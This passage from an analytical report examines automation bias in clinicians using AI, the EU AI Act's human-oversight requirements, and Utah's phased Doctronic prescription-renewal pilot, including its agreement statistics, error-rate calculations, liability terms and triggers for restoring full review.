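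*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, comments on a study by Okumura and colleagues that suggests the opposite of the Polish result. Its title calls the finding "a reassuring signal" for colonoscopy with AI. The question is therefore still open, and the Polish result is better treated as a warning than as an estimate of how much skill clinicians lose by using AI.

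### Whether the clinician should answer first

One way to limit automation bias is to have clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, so they corrected more of its errors but also rejected more of its good advice. The practice therefore suits an AI that is often wrong better than one that is nearly always right.

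Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether 70 American doctors did better answering before or after they saw an analysis by a version of GPT-4, which also compared its analysis with theirs. Doctors averaged 75% with ordinary resources, 82% if they answered first and 85% if they saw the AI's analysis first. The two orders did not differ significantly overall, but the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Neither order took significantly longer.

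The AI alone averaged 87% and the researchers did not insert errors, so most of the advice in this trial was good. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order would protect doctors from a bad recommendation. Some doctors were still misled. Among those who answered first, scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they saw the AI's analysis, though they rose in 52.

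The trial also found a flaw in how the AI gave second opinions. When doctors answered first, the AI received their answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation when it came partly from their own answers. Designers can avoid the problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's.

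Clinicians who form their own judgement before seeing AI output don't always check that output actively. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) asked radiology residents why they had changed their assessments after seeing AI output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked. But when they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement, so they had not necessarily seen anything new in the image.

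### Explanations, warnings and selective display

An explanation should help a doctor spot a wrong recommendation, but the evidence that it does is weak. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases. A control group worked alone, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

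Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists judge when to trust the model. The data fit at least as well with the explanation that radiologists in that group received better advice, because asking GPT-4 for its reasoning also made its diagnoses more accurate (80% compared with 75%). The advantage of showing the reasoning remained after statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong.

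The radiologists' responses to wrong diagnoses are more direct evidence. They followed a wrong diagnosis 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 25% or 31% of the time when it came with only a brief text, depending on whether that text was correct. The reasoning therefore did little to help them reject errors. They did worse with the list of five diagnoses, following its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases, perhaps because a list seems to cover every possibility.

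Warnings about a specific recommendation look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

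The ratings came from three language models of other families, so the light was a simple second opinion. Other models can probably detect an error planted by a researcher more easily than one ChatGPT makes itself, because models often share the same gaps. If all four made the same mistake, the doctor would see a green light next to a wrong answer. The trial also tested the two parts of the warning together, so it can't show which one helped.

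Designers can instead show the AI's opinion only when the clinician needs it. In the German PRAIM study, alerts appeared only after a radiologist had dismissed a suspicious scan. This design can catch omissions without influencing the first reading, but the radiologist can still reject a correct alert.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested related designs with 199 people who were not clinicians. Those who had to ask for the AI's advice, wait for it or answer before seeing it followed wrong advice less often than those who received the advice immediately with an explanation. The designs that reduced these errors most also got the lowest ratings, so a hospital that chooses software based on staff preference may choose a less safe version.

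### Practice without the system

Several of the letters about the colonoscopy study recommend regular sessions with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately. The audit is the more useful proposal for now, because if a department records only results with AI, its clinicians could lose unaided skill for years before an outage revealed it.

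There is little evidence that regular sessions without AI preserve skill. In the months after AI was introduced, the Polish doctors did 648 colonoscopies without it and 734 with it, so if the fall in detection was real, it happened even though nearly half of their examinations were unaided. Ordinary work without AI may not be enough, since a doctor who misses an adenoma usually never finds out. Practice on recorded examinations with known answers would give her that feedback, but studies still need to test whether the benefit carries over to patients.

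### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency towards "automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

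Medical software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for such products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as recruitment, the duties start on 2 December 2027. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices into a part of the Act where Article 14 doesn't apply to them directly.

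Article 14 requires that oversight be possible, but making users aware of automation bias protects only weakly against it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had spent 20 hours learning about language models and their errors, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. A maker could warn about automation bias in the manual and train every user, and users might still accept as many wrong diagnoses as before.

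### Green's objection and the case for a human check

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people often can't provide the oversight these policies require. They follow bad advice, override good advice and seldom improve the outcome. He also thinks such policies do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe and shift the blame for its errors to the people overseeing it. He wants agencies to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and to submit that evidence to public review.

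The medical experiments support much of this. Inexperienced radiologists rated only a fifth of scans correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so a hospital that relied on them as a safeguard would have very little protection. Green wrote about public agencies, but a hospital has the same incentive to buy software first and name a doctor to oversee it afterwards.

There is still a good case for a human check in medicine. A program can fail in ways its tests never covered, and a doctor who knows the patient may notice that a recommendation makes no sense for that patient. The doctor can also ask questions, order another test and explain the decision. Even a check that catches a minority of errors can be worthwhile if it takes few resources and the missed errors would be serious. The aneurysm study suggests that some experts can resist false findings well, so the value of a check depends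 heavily on who does it.

Green's objection is strongest against a human check that nobody has tested. A hospital could test its clinicians on old cases with known diagnoses, mixing wrong recommendations with right ones, and count how many wrong ones they correct and how many right ones they wrongly change. If the clinicians do badly, the hospital can change the display, assign more experienced staff or stop counting their review as a safeguard. Article 14 would be much more useful if it required makers and hospitals to produce results from such tests.

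## Removing human review in stages

Software that prepares a decision saves a physician little time if she still has to approve every case. Regulators can reduce her checks in stages as evidence builds up. Under Utah's plan for Doctronic, an AI system that renews prescriptions, a physician first approves every renewal, later reviews renewals that have already gone to the pharmacy, and finally reviews only a sample.

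### From a pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic authorise renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs that a clinician has already prescribed. The system can't start a new drug or change a dose. Despite the title, this is the final contract, which state officials and the company signed in October 2025. A request goes through four steps:

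1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network for prescription records.
3. It asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either recommends renewal or escalates the request, which means passing it to a physician licensed in Utah.

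The system must escalate if Surescripts shows a different dose, if information conflicts, if the case exceeds preset complexity limits, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician. But if the system can't read the label or match the name, the patient gets only an email address for technical support. This prevents a wrong renewal but may leave the patient without tablets.

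The contract lists 192 drugs, from vitamin D to blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The monitoring exclusion is less strict than it sounds, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin even though kidney tests are relevant to it, according to the memo. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* reports that the state has since removed butalbital, a headache drug, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

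### The three phases

| Phase | Patients, under the signed contract | Physician's review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The contract set the threshold for ending prior review at 250 patients in total, although *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) reported it as 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. Under the contract's rule, 250 patients on statins could have been enough to end prior review for blood thinners too. The state later changed the threshold to 250 prescriptions within each medication group, and it must still approve each group before that group advances. If the groups are the nine classes in the drug list, phase one now covers at least 2,250 prescriptions.

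A risky drug can still go unnoticed in a group of safe ones. The original list put flecainide in the same class as common blood pressure tablets, so the first 250 prescriptions in that class might have included none for flecainide.

The pilot was still in phase one seven months after its launch, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had reported no move to phase two by late October 2026, when the contract's 12-month term was due to end. An extension is possible but not automatic. Doctronic therefore seems never to have renewed a prescription in Utah without a physician's approval, although early news reports described it as working without human oversight.

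### The first five months

In the first five months, Doctronic recommended renewal for 72% of requests and escalated the other 28%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Neither TechTarget nor Fierce Healthcare gives the number of requests, but Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The table converts the percentages to rates per 1,000 requests.

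| Doctronic's decision | Requests | Physician's first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 appropriate (91%), 65 needed more information (9%) |
| Escalated | 280 | 193 rightly escalated (69%), 87 overly cautious (31%) |

A second physician then looked at the cases in which the first had wanted more information. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals. Neither physician supported renewal in the remaining cases, about 22 of the 720.

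The second review apparently covered only disputed cases, so it could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also read the 655 approved renewals and wanted more information for 5% of them, another 33 would have been in dispute. The 91% is therefore the better measure of how often one physician accepts the system's recommendation.

The choice between the first-review and second-review figures could determine whether a system moves to the next stage. For newer pilots in which AI starts a treatment, Utah requires at least 95% agreement before physicians stop reviewing prescriptions in advance. Doctronic would meet that threshold on its second-review figure but not on its first. Its contract lists agreement as a benchmark but doesn't set a minimum.

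Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. Utah has started an independent evaluation, and the state's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, also list outside validation of the company's data.

### What 250 error-free cases can show

Suppose physicians find no serious errors in 250 cases. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p) multiplied by itself 250 times. The highest rate that the result leaves open, at 95% confidence, comes from

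(1 − p)^250 = 0.05, so p is about 0.012, or 1.2%

A system that made a serious error in 1.2% of cases would still have a one-in-20 chance of a clean record. Over 10,000 renewals, it would make about 120 such errors. The limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of error-free cases.

| Error-free cases | Highest error rate not excluded |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% |
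| 3,000 | 0.10% |

Doctronic's first two phases would together supply 1,250 cases under the original contract. Ruling out a rate of serious errors above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases if physicians find no serious errors, and about 4,700 if they find one.

The cases also have to be independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. If the system misses a patient's kidney disease, it may get all of her renewals wrong, so 250 prescriptions from 100 patients are weaker evidence than 250 prescriptions from 250 patients.

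The calculation also depends on reviewers noticing every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate of serious errors could still be 2.4% after 250 cases in which they found none.

A threshold of 250 cases may be ample for vitamin D, because a wrong renewal seldom does much harm, but it is low for a blood thinner. Regulators could instead choose a tolerable error rate for each group of drugs and calculate the number of cases from it. Requiring 3,000 cases in each of the nine groups would mean 27,000 reviews, which would be hard to justify for the safest drugs.

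Doctronic's supporters could object that nobody demands such a record from physicians. That objection is fair, and measuring how often physicians make serious errors on similar requests would settle it. A limit of 1.2% looks reasonable if they make one in every 100 renewals, but it is far too loose if they make one in every 2,000.

### When the physician and the system are both wrong

Suppose a patient takes the blood thinner apixaban and her kidneys have weakened since her last test. She doesn't know this, and Surescripts doesn't show it. Doctronic recommends renewal, and a physician who sees only what the system gathered agrees. The case counts as a success, although the patient may be at greater risk of bleeding.

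A patient might be harmed in the eighth week of a 90-day supply, when the drug group could already have advanced to phase two. Like a cancer that appears between screenings, the harm would then appear after the decision had been made. The patient might also go to a hospital that never informs Doctronic, and the contract requires the company to report only harm it becomes aware of.

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as "minor-to-moderate" at most. This is mildly reassuring for a small pilot with a physician checking each case, but it can't replace following up with the patients. The state could compare their hospital visits and missed doses with those of similar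 people who renewed prescriptions through ordinary clinics. The comparison should include people whose requests Doctronic turned away, since going without blood pressure tablets is also dangerous.

In *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), the state promised to track adherence, safety and costs. It has postponed most outcome measures until later phases. Measures of convenience can wait, but safety outcomes should inform the decision to leave phase one.

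Reviewers may also agree too readily. They work for the company, and most of the renewals they see are sound, so approval can become a habit. Seeing the system's recommendation first may add automation bias, as it did in the experiments with radiologists.

The physicians disagreed with 31% of the escalations, so they weren't simply following the system. But reviewers who lean towards renewal whatever the system recommends could also produce both this figure and the 91%. The state could check for this by having independent physicians decide some cases before they see Doctronic's answer, and by adding deliberately wrong recommendations and counting how many the usual reviewers catch.

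### The medical board's request to stop

In a letter of 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, which called for the pilot's immediate suspension. They argued that each renewal is a chance to reassess the treatment, and that without that reassessment, patients "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years" (quoted in News From The States). In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, which the clinician then has to judge as a possible effect of the drug.

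The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) replied that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. That was a good reason not to stop phase one, but the board objected to renewals without a physician's assessment, and those begin in phase two. The two sides have since formed a working group. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for physician oversight.

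The board assumes that clinicians actually reassess patients at ordinary renewals. The state counters in its memo that clinicians often approve requests from a queue with little review of recent tests. Mello (2026), in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, also acknowledges that many patients struggle to see a physician and that many long-term prescriptions change little. If the memo and Mello are both right, Doctronic could match current practice and still miss what a careful physician would find.

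### Whether Doctronic needs the patient's records

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected. Her health record may also contain laboratory results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options in its memo:

- require Doctronic to obtain the record or give the patient a free video appointment
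- require it to recommend these, and to note the reason if the patient declines
- leave the pilot unchanged

The office chose the second option. It cited an estimate that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude the people who most need the service. It also noted that pharmacists in Utah can already supply an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation. But such a refill normally covers a short gap, while Doctronic can renew a drug for 90 days. The memo acknowledges that past records matter most in long-term treatment.

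Optional records are easier to defend while a physician checks every renewal and can ask for a missing test. They are a poor basis for removing that physician, particularly since disagreements in the first five months usually arose from a need for more information. The memo partly addresses this by proposing stricter rules for certain drugs. For three blood thinners, Doctronic would have to ask about signs of bleeding, limit the first supply to 30 days and have current laboratory results on file. A physician would see the patient at about day 90.

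### The FDA and liability

The FDA told Politico that the pilot was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, thought the agency might leave the matter to the states or require authorisation later. By July the FDA had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), which also reported that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the contract leaves Doctronic subject to federal law, so the company depends partly on the FDA's choice not to intervene, which could change.

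Patients keep their right to sue. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the company must have malpractice insurance or cover the risk itself. However, the contract protects that physician from state discipline for relying on the system, provided she doesn't deal directly with the patient. In phase three, her name would be on many renewals that no physician had read. Courts have not yet decided how much care she would owe those patients, or whether to hold the software to the same standard as a physician.

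Doctronic's terms of service made it less clear who was liable, stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capping damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the cap for the pilot's renewals, and its later slides list clearer liability terms among the changes. Mello had earlier criticised the contract as unclear about who would answer for an injury, according to TechTarget.

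### What should bring full review back

The evidence from phase one applies only to the software, drugs and patients in that phase. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests, since physicians had found many escalations overly cautious. The tuned system would approve cases that the old one escalated, and the earlier reviews don't show how it handles those cases alone. The company should run the new version on stored cases before release. Physicians should then approve in advance every renewal that the old version would have escalated, until those cases have met their own threshold.

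A new drug should start in phase one with its own count. Pavelle hopes to add injections for diabetes and weight loss, and a good record with metformin tablets would be little evidence that the system asks the right questions about those injections.

Performance can also drift while the software stays the same. The patients may become older, or doctors may discover a new interaction between two drugs. Suppose physicians review 200 recommended renewals a month and normally dispute 9%, or 18. Chance alone would produce 30 or more disputes in fewer than one month in 100, so if the count gets that high, the company should restore full review until someone finds the cause. A sudden rise in the share of requests approved would be another warning, and the company can monitor that share without reviewers.

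Sampling is much less useful for detecting rare, serious errors. If Doctronic handled 2,000 renewals a month and made a serious error in one of every 1,000, it would make two serious errors a month. A 5% sample would include one of them about every ten months. Pharmacists and hospitals would probably notice the harm earlier, so they need an easy way to report it.

Utah already requires companies in its newer acne care and physiotherapy pilots to report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, after which physicians go back to reviewing every case. Doctronic's original contract has no automatic return to full review, although the state can end the pilot at any time. Some people on blood thinners bleed even when the prescription is right, so an automatic rule will sometimes restore review unnecessarily. Physicians would then have a few days of extra work before investigators cleared the system,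 but waiting for proof that the system was at fault could expose more patients to the same error.

The company also needs enough physicians to return to full review. At 2,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample requires 100 reviews, and full review would suddenly require 2,000. Without spare staff, requests would queue while patients ran out of medicine. Doctronic could reduce the load by restoring review only for the affected drugs, and arrange in advance for other clinics to take the overflow. Regulators should see that arrangement work in a drill before they let the system leave phase one.
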